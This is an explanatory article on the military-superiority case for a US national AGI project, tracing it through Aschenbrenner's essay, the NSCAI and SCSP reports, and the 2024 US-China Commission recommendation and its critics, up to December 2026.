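# Military-superiority rationales in proposals for a national AGI project

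## What is a national AGI project, and what is the military-superiority case for one?

A national AGI project is a state-funded and state-directed effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. The state might run the project through its own agency or through contracts with companies. In the United States, the idea went from online essays to an official recommendation to Congress in about eighteen months. Its best-known advocates made much the same argument, that the country that builds AGI first will gain a military or strategic advantage over its rivals, and the rival they had in mind was China. This argument, the superiority rationale, covers who should build AGI and how soon, but not what such a project would make.

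### What the terms cover

Writers on the subject define AGI differently. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (2024), in *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies*, defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains", and added that they would "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". The second phrase sets a higher standard than the first and is close to what most people call superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who made the fullest early case for a national project in the chapter *IV. The Project* of *Situational Awareness*, sets a lower standard. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, summarises his definition as technology that can automate complex knowledge work at or above the human level.

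Most of the military claims concern superintelligence, but the proposals are for building AGI. The link between the two is the expectation that AGI would automate AI research and so improve very quickly, which many authors call an intelligence explosion. Someone who doubts this link could accept that AGI is coming without accepting that it would win wars.

"National project" is used equally loosely. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, describes a range of government control and studies the strongest form, in which the state brings AGI development into a single project under its direct command. The state could do this without nationalising any companies. The Defense Production Act lets the president compel companies to accept contracts that promote national defence and control the distribution of scarce materials. A government that used it to buy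 most of the computing power could, in effect, stop large training runs anywhere else, though lawyers dispute how far the act's powers extend. Aschenbrenner has in mind a looser arrangement, a joint venture of AI labs, cloud companies and government, with the Pentagon dealing with the labs roughly as it deals with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, offer the most testable definition, a project that the US government starts, that pools private computing resources, and that spends a share of national income like that of the Manhattan Project or the Apollo moon programme at its peak.

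A dual-use technology has both civilian and military applications, and nobody disputes that AGI would be one. A programme's default deliverable is what it produces first and most unless someone decides otherwise. In one of Aschenbrenner's examples, Boeing built long-range bombers with the US military and only afterwards used what it had learned to build the 707 airliner. The technology was dual-use throughout, but the bomber was the default deliverable, and the airliner required a separate decision by a private company.

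### The argument in four steps

Authors differ in emphasis, but the superiority rationale comes down to this:

1. AGI, or the superintelligence that soon follows it, gives its first owner a decisive military advantage: a lead large enough to defeat a rival's forces, on some accounts including its nuclear forces, at low cost to oneself.
2. If the United States does not get there first, a rival will, by building the system or by stealing it.
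3. Private companies cannot win this race, or keep what they build secure, on their own.
4. The state must therefore lead.

Aschenbrenner asserts all four. He thinks a lead of months could prove decisive in a war, and that the entire US arsenal will probably be obsolete by the early 2030s. In a milder version of the second step, Poneman (2024) wrote in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa* only that being overtaken by China "could significantly alter the geostrategic balance of power", which falls well short of decisive victory.

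The argument for the third step is mostly about security. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) says that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American lab. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a more cautious finding from RAND, a policy research institute, that companies may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) without government help. Another argument concerns money and computing power. Berg and Ho estimate that a national project could carry out a training run about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's by the end of 2027, about two years ahead of the existing trend. Just pooling the computing power that American companies already had would bring the largest runs forward by about a year. Berg and Ho assume ample money and political support, and they do not recommend the project.

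The risk of theft alone is not enough to support the last step, from state protection to state leadership, because the government could guard the data centres and vet the staff while companies went on designing the models. Aschenbrenner also argues for state leadership because he believes that only an elected government should command a weapon this powerful, and that the crucial year will be so chaotic that only a wartime chain of command could cope. He admits that he is "not confident" a government project would be competent either.

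He also calls his main claim "descriptive". He predicts that the national security state will step in by 2027 or 2028, whether anyone likes it or not. But in the same chapter he describes the project as the only sane option, so he is both forecasting a national project and recommending one. Governments' tendency to take control of decisive weapons supports the forecast but not the recommendation.

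Some of the clearest accounts of the strategy come from people who reject it. One is *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI. According to the paper, the United States would have to keep a substantial lead, escape sabotage and escalation by rivals, prevent the technology from spreading, keep control of an intelligence explosion, and then turn technical superiority into a stable international order. The team regards the plan as extremely dangerous and prefers a worldwide halt. It also describes one course in which governments leave development largely to companies, and another in which rival powers restrain each other by threatening to sabotage dangerous projects. The four-step argument does not address these alternatives, and a complete case for a national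 project would have to show that it is better than them.

### Four aims that proposals run together

"Winning the race" can mean at least four things. One is superiority over a rival, which gives the rationale its name. Another is denial, or keeping AGI out of a rival's hands. The governance team treats denial as the first goal of a US project and advancing American capabilities as a separate, second goal. A third meaning is defence against new threats, whoever uses them, such as the superhuman hacking, drone swarms and engineered pathogens that Aschenbrenner lists. A fourth is economic leadership, which includes having the leading companies, the export markets and the power to set standards.

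Official texts tend to state several of these aims together. The commission wrote that the country with the lead in key technologies will "tip the balance of power in its favor and reap economic benefits". On its *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* site, the White House describes the prize for the largest AI ecosystem as "the economic and security rewards". Combining the aims is sensible rhetoric, since it gives every listener a reason to agree, but it provides little guidance for a programme because the four aims call for different products.

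Denial relies on export controls, guarded data centres and ways to inspect other countries' chips, all of which a state could pursue without building AGI. A programme founded for defence would produce patched software, hardened power grids and medical countermeasures, many of which are just as useful when other countries have them too. One founded for economic leadership would measure its success by what people buy and use. Superiority differs from these aims because it requires an advantage that other countries lack. It therefore favours secrecy and capabilities that can be used against someone: tools for breaking into networks, better targeting, new weapons, and intelligence work (espionage, surveillance and analysis) for spy agencies and armed forces.

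In practice, the aims overlap. The same software can find flaws for defenders to fix or for attackers to exploit. Aschenbrenner expects defensive applications to come first, but he also wants an American-led nonproliferation regime with enforcement "if necessary", and enforcement against a nuclear-armed state takes considerable offensive power. However, he would also offer countries that joined the regime, including non-democracies, the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and a promise not to use it offensively against them.

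Proposals that start from a different aim call for different products. The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* used the wartime name for research into how powerful systems might go wrong. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes an "Apollo project" in place of a race to AGI, including security mechanisms built into chips and a civilian science programme under the Department of Energy, the National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health. An essay in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, also prefers Apollo as the model, but for a broad national effort that would still pursue leadership in AGI.

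### The Manhattan Project

Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, judges that nuclear comparisons have won out over at least fifty other analogies for AI. The Manhattan Project was the US Army's wartime programme to build an atomic bomb. Aschenbrenner recounts that it started slowly. After Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt in 1939, the government formed a committee on uranium, but the physicist Enrico Fermi got only $6,000 for his research, and the full-scale effort did not begin until December 1941. *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI* credits the Army's engineers, military police and counterintelligence units with building and guarding the secret cities where the scientists worked. Its publisher, the Washington think tank CSIS, would like the Army to repeat that role. At its peak, the Manhattan Project took 0.4% of US national income. The same share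 today would be about $122 billion, by Berg and Ho's estimate. The vice president and most of Congress did not know about it. The project's only product was a weapon, which the Army first tested in the New Mexico desert in July 1945. The United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan the following month.

The parallel with the Manhattan Project is weakest when it comes to the product. Everyone in charge knew they were paying for a uranium bomb, which has a single use, whereas AGI would have thousands of uses and somebody would have to choose among them. Poneman, who takes the Chinese challenge seriously, points to another difference, that governments are already too late to monopolise control of the technology.

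### Proposals from 2023 to 2025

- 2023: the Foundation for American Innovation's Samuel Hammond proposes a Manhattan Project for AI safety.
- 4 June 2024: Aschenbrenner publishes *Situational Awareness* and forecasts a government AGI project by 2027 or 2028.
- 19 November 2024: the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Annual Report to Congress* (2024) appears, with a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI among its recommendations.
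- February 2025: Energy Secretary Chris Wright calls the AI race "Manhattan Project 2", a slogan more than a plan.
- March 2025: the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, Alexandr Wang of Scale AI and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety argue against a government-backed project, as Nusca (2025), in *The problem with a Manhattan Project for AGI*, reports.
- Spring 2025: *America's Superintelligence Project* sets out, after a year's research, what founding and securing such a project would take.
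- 24 November 2025: President Trump signs the order for the Genesis Mission, a federal programme of AI for science.

### Where things stand in December 2026

Private companies build frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day, and the heads of firms such as OpenAI and Anthropic decide when to release them. Gibbons compares this concentration of power to the president's sole authority over nuclear weapons. When Hastings-Woodhouse wrote in 2025, OpenAI's o3 model was already beating PhD-level experts on advanced science questions. Models have improved a lot since, especially in mathematics and software, but no one has yet shown a system that meets the commission's test of surpassing the sharpest human minds at every task. Since September 2026, an executive order has required federal agencies to call all AI "super intelligence". Vincent (2026) explains in *Questions about DOD’s frontier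 AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the new name marks no technical milestone and that researchers still use "superintelligence" for hypothetical future systems.

The United States has not founded a national AGI project. The Genesis Mission comes closest, and the administration presents it as this generation's Manhattan Project. But its stated goal is to double American scientific productivity in ten years, according to CSIS's *The Genesis Mission*. It sets up a platform that links federal supercomputers, datasets, scientific models and automated laboratories, according to LawAI, a legal research group. By July 2026 agencies had committed just over $5 billion to 278 projects, Stan (2026) reports in *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*. Even if they spent all of that in a single year, it would be about 4% of the Manhattan Project's peak annual spending by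 Berg and Ho's measure. Genesis also does not pool private computing power under the state. In *Likening Trump’s AI mission to the Manhattan Project is sadly mistaken*, Zhang complains that Washington is waiting in line like any other customer for technology it does not control.

The administration's other actions are consistent with this. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that at the September launch of an accord with AI companies, the vice president praised working with the industry rather than regulating it. ABC News, in *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026), describes the "Super Intelligence Force" that Trump announced in October as a task force for keeping the country in the lead. Government ownership is still disputed. Adam Thierer opposed it in June in the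 R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), while Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, still demanded it at the end of October, arguing that oligarchs should not own a weapon of mass destruction.

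## How did military rivalry with China become a frame for US AI policy?

The belief that the United States must beat China at AI was established in Washington several years before Congress received a recommendation to build AGI. Its fullest early statement came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a temporary body that Congress created in 2018 and which delivered its final report in March 2021. The commissioners wanted the armed forces and spy agencies to start using AI quickly and the government to spend far more on research, most of it civilian. They did not ask for a crash programme to build AGI.

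### A commission with a defence mandate

Congress set up the commission through the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2019, which President Trump signed on 13 August 2018. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) names Representative Elise Stefanik, who chaired a House armed services subcommittee on emerging threats, as the key lawmaker behind it. Members of Congress appointed 12 of the 15 commissioners. In a signing statement, the White House (2018) welcomed the commission but questioned the congressional appointments, because the act placed the commission in the executive branch.

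According to the *Preface* to NSCAI's final report, Congress wanted advice on developing AI to "comprehensively address the national security and defense needs of the United States". The act also listed competitiveness, basic research, the workforce, ethics and the risks of military use as things to examine, but a commission with a national security mandate was always going to treat AI as a security matter, whatever it learned about China.

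Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, chaired the commission, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence, was vice chair. VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report* lists several members from large technology companies: Safra Catz, the chief executive of Oracle; Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientist; Andrew Moore, who ran AI at Google Cloud; and Andy Jassy, who was about to become Amazon's chief executive.

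### What the commissioners wrote about China and war

NSCAI's *Final Report* said that America's technological predominance was under threat for the first time since the Second World War. The commissioners thought China had "the might, talent, and ambition" to become the world leader in AI within a decade if trends did not change. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work called China "an AI peer in many areas and an AI leader in some applications" and described a contest of values, pointing to China's use of AI for surveillance and repression. The commission still thought the United States could compete without ending joint research or cutting off all trade in technology, as Klein reported in the South China Morning Post.

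The commissioners' military warning was narrower than later claims. They wrote that American forces might lose their "competitive military-technical advantage" within ten years unless the military adopted AI faster. They feared that the Pentagon would fail to use AI, which could happen even if every leading lab were American. They proposed making the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies "AI-ready" by 2025, mostly through shared digital infrastructure, faster purchasing, and the retirement of weapons that could not work with AI. NSCAI's *AI and Warfare* begins its description of an AI-ready department with "baseline digital literacy" for the troops. The commissioners also expected intelligence work to gain more from AI than any other national security mission.

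The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) opposed a global ban on weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* gives three reasons. First, states had been discussing such weapons at the United Nations since 2014 without agreeing on a definition. Second, verifying compliance would require foreign inspectors to read the code inside a country's weapons, which few governments would allow. Third, Russia and China would probably make empty promises, so a treaty would restrain only the countries that keep their word. The commissioners held that a human must authorise an attack but need not approve each step that follows. They were open to narrower agreements, including limits on particular technologies once someone found a way to verify compliance.

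Their third reason rests partly on a judgment that there was "little evidence" of rigorous weapons reviews in rival countries. They conceded that Russia and China keep such procedures secret, if they have any, so the lack of public evidence is only weak evidence of how those countries behave. They also had some direct evidence, since Russia had sent poorly performing ground robots into combat in Syria and a Chinese manufacturer was advertising an armed drone as capable of autonomous lethal strikes.

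The commissioners also warned that if battles came to depend on AI, competing states might rush untested systems into service and favour designs that left people less time to intervene. To reduce these risks, they proposed a public commitment that only humans may authorise the use of nuclear weapons, regular security talks with China, shared testing standards, and research into verification and into stopping the spread of AI-enabled weapons.

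### How much of the programme was civilian

Four-fifths of the proposed research money was for civilian work. The commissioners wanted non-defence spending on AI research to double every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026, which implies about $2 billion in 2022. For defence research they wanted at least $8 billion a year, according to Defense One (2021). Together these total the $40 billion that Schmidt and Work called "a modest down payment". They suggested perhaps $35 billion more to revive US chip manufacturing.

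The contents page of NSCAI's *The Final Report* lists sixteen chapters, only four of which deal mainly with the armed forces and intelligence. All four are in the first half, "Defending America in the AI Era", alongside chapters on threats to American society, government hiring, the reliability of AI systems and civil liberties. The other eight chapters, under "Winning the Technology Competition", cover civilian subjects: immigration, research funding, patents, chips, export controls and alliances. Counting chapters is a crude measure, since one may contain a single large proposal and another a dozen small ones.

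The commissioners used rivalry with China to justify nearly all their proposals, including civilian measures a government might adopt anyway. They called for a second "National Defense Education Act" to improve schools and pay for fellowships, and they wanted the government to treat patent policy as a national security priority. Yet although they started from a defence mandate and a military rival, they asked for four civilian research dollars for every defence dollar. This counts against a simple view of weapons drift, the movement of a research programme towards weapons and intelligence uses beyond its stated purpose. But these were only recommendations, and they cannot show what a funded programme under the same pressures would have produced.

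### The objections and the replies

*National Security AI Commission Recommends Ramping Up a Military Tech Race*, in The Nation, criticized race rhetoric, arguing that the commission had reinforced a belief already common among senior officials of both parties that the United States was in a long struggle with China for supremacy and might lose. The commissioners had answered a similar charge in their interim report. In a passage quoted by Breaking Defense (2019), they wrote that they were "not glorifying the prospect of AI-enabled warfare", but that states almost always use new technology to pursue power and America's competitors were doing so. That is a fair reason to study military AI, but it does not address the worry that an official American call to win would encourage China to try harder.

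The conflicts of interest were easy to see. The commission wanted the government to pay for large-scale cloud computing, which Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle all sell. VentureBeat reported that perceived conflicts led Moore and Horvitz to abstain on the chapters about the Pentagon's digital foundations and public funding for AI research. NSCAI defended itself by citing five public sessions lasting about fifteen hours in all, more than 2,500 pages released in response to information requests, and 700 pages of drafts posted for comment. This openness helped outsiders scrutinise the commission's work, but it did not remove the conflicts. The abstentions addressed them more directly, though only for two of the sixteen chapters.

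Critics of the weapons chapter had the most specific complaints. The Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* contrasted the commission's confidence in properly tested weapons with the view of many human rights and arms control advocates that fully autonomous weapons cannot be trusted to obey the laws of war. A critic at Just Security, a law and policy forum, thought the commissioners had considered too little the danger to civilians. Someone who launches an autonomous weapon does not choose the specific target, and the weapon's unpredictability might kill bystanders as well as escalate a war between states.

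The commissioners' best reply is that they gave the subject a chapter and five recommendations, and that better target recognition might save civilians by reducing mistaken attacks. Their strongest argument against a treaty is the difficulty of verification, which is a real obstacle. Their argument about definitions is weaker, because negotiators often settle definitions while writing a treaty.

### What became policy

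The commission began sending recommendations to Congress in 2019, before its final report. In the preface to that report, in March 2021, it said that Congress had adopted a number of them in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2021 and that the executive branch had taken up others. The preface does not list them, so the commission's influence is hard to measure. Congress passed the chip subsidies the commission wanted in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, but the industry and many in Congress wanted them too.

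One of the commission's main institutional proposals was a Technology Competitiveness Council in the White House, led by the vice president, that would do for technology what the National Security Council does for foreign policy. The proposal made no progress for years, and in January 2025 the commission's successor, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), was still asking for such a council. SCSP offered *Welcome to the Arena* (2025), its comparison of American and Chinese technology, partly as a sample of what the council might produce.

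Two of the proposals for restraint made more progress, at least formally. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026), written for SCSP's newsletter, describes how the White House announced a regular US-China dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents after Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026. The commission had wanted a more military dialogue, in which defence officials would discuss how a conventional war might escalate. Neither government agreed to slow down, and Trump said afterwards that he still meant to outpace China.

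### From the commission to AGI

SCSP took over the commission's work in October 2021 as a private nonprofit. Schmidt chairs it, and Work has sat on its board of advisers, along with Mac Thornberry, the former congressman the 2021 defence act is named after. SCSP is modelled on a study group that Henry Kissinger led in the 1950s, when the Soviet Union was seeking nuclear parity.

SCSP's *Vision for Competitiveness*, published in May 2024, takes its form from another Cold War document, NSC-68, the secret 1950 paper that called for a military build-up and the worldwide containment of communism. SCSP quotes Dean Acheson, then secretary of state, as saying that NSC-68's purpose was to "bludgeon the mass mind of 'top government'" until the president could both make a decision and have it carried out. SCSP wrote that other nations would "undoubtedly strive to be the first" to achieve AGI and that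 the United States must organise for its arrival, though it admitted that the definition of AGI was still changing. According to *Eric Schmidt's blueprint for US technology strategy*, a summary posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, SCSP also called for a collective national effort to win the AGI race and for investment in preventing misuse and misaligned systems.

By January 2025, SCSP's *Memorandum for President-Elect Trump's Transition Team* had made the proposal concrete. It recommended several parallel programmes on the Manhattan model, "dedicated to acquiring AGI platforms and applications for national security purposes". One would be a computing cluster on a military base near Washington, with a general in command and the president's AI adviser overseeing the work. This location would speed up permits and construction and give officials ready access to the results. The memo also called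 for options from the National Security Council to "destroy, disrupt, or delay" AGI systems that others had turned into weapons against the United States. It proposed international cooperation on AGI security and money for civilian agencies as well, but the programmes themselves were intended for national security use from the start.

The memo had thinner evidence of a Chinese state effort. It named two Beijing institutes that openly aim at AGI, and SCSP's David Lin repeated the point to Congress's U.S.-China commission a month later. He added that DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose model had just startled American observers, had no direct connection to the government (Lin 2025, *Testimony Before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*).

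### What changed between 2021 and 2024

In 2021 the commissioners described AI as a collection of technologies that depended on talent, data, hardware and much else. It was "not a single technology breakthrough", they wrote, and the race for supremacy in it was unlike the race to the moon. On that view, a crash programme would have no definite goal. Schmidt and Work's precedent for heavy spending was the interstate highway system, a public work for general use. Four years later the commission's successor organisation was citing the Manhattan Project and the wartime committee that preceded it.

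The assessment of China hardly changed, so it cannot explain the difference. The commissioners had warned in 2021 that China might overtake the United States within a decade, and SCSP's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) still rated the lead as "contested". The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which made the first official recommendation for an AGI programme in November 2024, raised the familiar concern that Chinese technology might erode deterrence in the Pacific.

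The idea of AI had changed. SCSP dates the new age to November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and describes ChatGPT as a prelude to more powerful systems, including AGI. Once people could imagine one system that did nearly everything, they could also imagine being first to build it. They also began to expect AGI sooner. SCSP wrote in 2025 that AGI might arrive between 2025 and 2027, though its source was an interview with the head of Anthropic, an AI developer.

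According to *America's Superintelligence Project*, people in Silicon Valley had been discussing a Manhattan Project for superintelligence for years before Aschenbrenner's June 2024 essay brought the idea to a wide audience. He gets much of the credit for bringing it to Washington, perhaps too much, since SCSP had called for a national effort a month earlier. Silicon Valley and SCSP seem to have reached similar conclusions separately, the former from expectations about AI and the latter from a rivalry with China that it had been describing since 2019. The rivalry did not settle the question for Schmidt, who co-authored a paper opposing a Manhattan Project in March 2025, two months after SCSP, which he chairs, had asked for Manhattan-style programmes.

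## What did the US-China Commission recommend in 2024, and on what evidence?

The US-China commission (USCC) made the first official recommendation for an AGI programme in its 2024 report. Congress created the commission in October 2000 to report each year on how trade and economic ties with China affect national security. Unlike the NSCAI, it is permanent, and AI is one of many subjects it covers. The 2024 report also covers unsafe consumer goods, Taiwan and China's dealings in the Middle East. The commission can only advise Congress, which decides whether to act.

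USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* contains 32 recommendations. The commissioners picked out ten as the most important and put the AGI programme first. All 12 members voted to approve the report, and the covering letter records no dissent. Because they voted on the report as a whole, the vote doesn't show how strongly each member favoured the AGI programme.

### The recommendation, clause by clause

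The recommendation, about 130 words long, begins by urging Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program". The commissioners did not say whether the project should resemble the original in size, speed, secrecy or military command. The two actions they then listed look more like a purchasing programme, in which companies build the technology under government contracts. The Manhattan Project also relied on contractors, but the Army was in charge of them.

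The programme's purpose is "racing to and acquiring" an AGI capability. "Racing" implies a rival, and although the commissioners did not name one here, the report's subject makes clear that it is China. "Acquiring" makes possession the goal, so the programme would succeed once it had AGI, regardless of what anyone then did with it.

The AGI definition sets two standards, "as good as" people and better than the sharpest of them, which makes it hard to tell when AGI has been achieved. The two do not fit together even if the second is read charitably as a prediction about any system that meets the first. A machine that matched competent people in every field would outdo any individual overall, because no one is good at everything, but it would not beat the best mathematician at mathematics. An official deciding whether a contractor had delivered AGI would need to know which standard applied.

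The first of the two actions is to give the executive branch "broad multiyear contracting authority", with money for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies "and others". Congress usually funds agencies a year at a time. Multiyear authority would let the government commit to several years of purchases, which matters to a company deciding whether to build a data centre that will take years to pay for itself.

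The second action is for the defence secretary to give a "DX rating" to "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem". The rating is part of the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, the rules for using the Defense Production Act to give government orders priority. Most rated defence orders have the lower rating, DO, and suppliers must fill them before ordinary commercial orders when they cannot deliver everything on time. DX orders go ahead of both. The Pentagon reserves DX for programmes of the highest national priority. Defence Secretary Robert Gates gave it in 2007 to the mine-resistant trucks that American troops needed in Iraq, and President Kennedy gave it to the Apollo programme in 1962.

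A DX rating decides who gets scarce parts first. It does not decide who pays for them or what the finished product is for, so Apollo could have one without being a weapons programme. The commissioners' wording is very broad, since an AI "ecosystem" could include chips, servers, cooling equipment and electrical transformers. A rating that broad would give AI data centres priority over most weapons programmes for the same parts. It would also give each order less of an advantage, because one DX order does not outrank another.

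### What the commissioners left out

The Commission named no lead agency and set no budget or deadline. Digital Watch's *Congressional panel pushes for AI investment to counter China* also noted the lack of specific funding plans. The Commission attached no safety condition, such as a requirement to show that the system would stay under human control, and listed no uses for the system.

The commissioners gave more detail on policing chip exports than on building AGI. Their recommendation on export controls, three places below the one on AGI, proposed a task force with its own budget and staff that would report to the national security adviser, and named five departments that should send members. They also wanted the Commerce Department to tell Congress about certain export licences within 30 days of granting them. The AGI recommendation lacks such detail partly because it is brief, and Congress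 would have had to write the details into a bill anyway.

The lack of a list of uses mainly affects what the programme would produce. If Congress did not supply a list, whoever controlled the contracts would choose the uses. The defence secretary is the only official the commissioners named, but this only weakly suggests a military customer because their recommendation would give contracting authority to the executive branch as a whole.

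### The military case and the economic case

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission explained its recommendation in the report's third chapter, on emerging technologies. It warned that China's rapid progress "threatens U.S. economic and military leadership". The Commission discussed the two kinds of leadership together throughout, and emphasized technologies that reward the first mover.

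The Commission bases its economic case for AI on productivity, new products and an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that AI could add up to $4.4 trillion a year to the world economy. Most of the AI section, about twenty pages, compares American and Chinese chips, computing power, models, data and researchers. About six pages then cover military uses, disinformation and robots.

The commissioners expected AI to help the Chinese armed forces sort through satellite images and intercepted signals, find American forces in a war over Taiwan, and strike them quickly. They relied on a study by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University research group, of almost 2,000 Chinese military contracts from April to November 2020. Only 119 appeared to be directly related to AI. Of those, 38% were for autonomous vehicles, 17% for intelligence and surveillance, and just 4%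 each for target recognition and for command and control. The commissioners cautioned that the sample was small, unclassified and predated ChatGPT. They also described obstacles for China, including a lack of data from real wars and a Communist Party leadership that may not want to let software make military decisions.

This is a reasonable case for taking Chinese military AI seriously, but it concerns drones, image recognition and faster staff work. None of these requires AGI, which the AI section does not mention. The commissioners never explained why a system that matched people at everything would shift the military balance, or by how much. They assumed that a first-mover advantage in AI would carry over to AGI.

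Some of the commission's own evidence also weakens the case for a crash programme. The commissioners judged that the United States was ahead in advanced chips, total computing power, cloud services and AI models. They cited an estimate that Chinese firms were about five years behind in high-volume production of leading-edge logic chips, and the view of Alibaba's chairman that Chinese AI developers trailed American ones by at least two years. They also noted in passing that national security uses probably need only a fraction of the computing infrastructure that the commercial market does. They blamed China's state-directed system for waste, quoting research that most of its public investment funds "fail to live up to their ambitions". An advocate could argue that a lead is worth protecting and that a well-run American programme would avoid these mistakes, but the commissioners did not, and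 their proposal named no one to manage the programme, which makes the second claim harder to support.

### The hearing in February 2024

The chapter draws on the commission's hearing of 1 February 2024, expert consultations, and public sources. The hearing transcript, USCC's *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition* (2024), includes a panel on military modernisation called "China's Race to Transform its Military Through AI and Quantum".

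Commissioner Jacob Helberg, who co-chaired the hearing, made the clearest argument for superiority in the commission's material, though his opening statement did not mention AGI. He called AI "a factory for intelligence" that could find flaws in software or spot tanks in a satellite image. China has four times the population of the United States, and he reasoned that if its workers became as productive as American ones, its economy could be four times as large and its armed forces perhaps four times as strong. He concluded that "parity means the West is losing" and that American policy should aim at dominance.

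The arithmetic explains why an American strategist might not be content with parity. But it is an argument for leading in technology generally, and would apply equally to robots or batteries. It also assumes that China could match American productivity across its whole economy, which is much harder than matching the best American AI labs.

The witnesses were more cautious. Helberg asked whether the Chinese military was training models to target Americans with propaganda. Nathan Beauchamp-Mustafaga of RAND could not point to any public Chinese research that showed this, but said he would not be surprised if it were happening. Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, thought it "prudent to assume" so, but acknowledged that good public information was lacking. Asked how the United States should respond to China's use of military AI, Stokes proposed improving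 American capabilities, slowing the most dangerous Chinese ones, and working with other countries, sometimes including China, on rules for the technology.

The hearing took place four months before Aschenbrenner's essay was published. The commissioners may well have taken up the idea of an AGI programme later in the year, but the chapter does not include the source of the idea.

### Helberg's claim and Lovely's objection

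When the report came out in November, Helberg told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI" and that Americans should take this extremely seriously. Digital Watch paraphrased him as highlighting China's rapid advances in AGI, which is a stronger claim because it implies that AGI already existed, when nobody had it.

The journalist Garrison Lovely searched the 793-page report for the evidence and found only a handful of references to AGI, all in the passages recommending that the United States build it. He argued that the commission had presented China's well-documented wish to lead the world in AI, and that Helberg had spoken as if this were the same as a drive to build AGI. Lovely did not deny that China was racing. He compared the episode to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians campaigned for a build-up against a Soviet missile force that turned out to consist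 of four intercontinental missiles.

Lovely also listed technical mistakes. The commissioners wrote about "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and called OpenAI, a company, "a closed model". They also wrote that generative AI can "transmit algorithms into text", which makes no sense.

The errors weaken the main argument only slightly. Someone can confuse a chatbot with the model behind it and still be right that AGI would be enormously important, and many people who never make such mistakes expect it soon. Lovely replied that these were basic factual errors, and that a commission whose first recommendation was an arms race should have had someone competent read the draft. That is a fair criticism of the commission's expertise and gives Congress a reason to seek better advice before spending the money, but it isn't evidence about whether China is racing.

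The missing evidence is a more serious problem. Lovely thought that the commission's failure to find any was itself a sign that there was little to find. That depends on how hard the commissioners looked. They studied China's AI plans, subsidies and companies at length, so they would probably have found a public state programme for AGI, but they might have missed a secret one. They visited Taiwan and Japan that year but not China. *US party heads to China to examine national security implications* (Wu, 2026) reports that their trip there in July 2026 was the first of its kind since 2019. They also received classified briefings, and the commission explained that insights from these could go into a classified annex. Helberg may therefore have known something he could not publish, though he gave no hint of it, and the public cannot weigh evidence of that kind. Three months after the report,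 Lin told the commission about two Beijing institutes, which are public evidence but fall well short of a national race.

### What followed

By the time of the next report, in November 2025, Helberg and three other commissioners had left. USCC's *2025 Report to Congress* (2025) again picks out ten key recommendations. Nine are public, and none of them calls for an AGI programme. The tenth, on "advanced technology competition" with China, is in a classified annex, so outsiders cannot tell whether the commissioners dropped the idea or moved it there.

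The public project in 2025 was a national goal called "Quantum First", to gain an advantage in quantum computing by 2030. Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025) presented it as an initiative for quantum technology and AI together, but the actions the commissioners listed are all about quantum technology. They planned it far more fully than the AGI programme:

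| | AGI programme, 2024 | Quantum First, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | None | 2030 |
| Intended uses | None listed | Cryptography, drug discovery, materials science |
| New institution | None named | A software engineering institute |
| Budget | "Associated funding" | "Significant funding", with no figure |
| Position on China | Not stated in the recommendation | Presumes that China is racing and hiding its best work |

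The last row is the most telling, because in 2025 the commissioners wrote openly that they were presuming a Chinese race "for the purposes of this recommendation", whereas in 2024 Helberg had stated a similar belief about AGI as a fact. Stating the presumption let readers ask whether it was sensible and what would follow if it were wrong. Two of the three listed uses are largely civilian, even though the commissioners justified the goal partly by the advantage it would bring in "intelligence and targeting", so a body devoted to rivalry with China was evidently able to specify civilian products.

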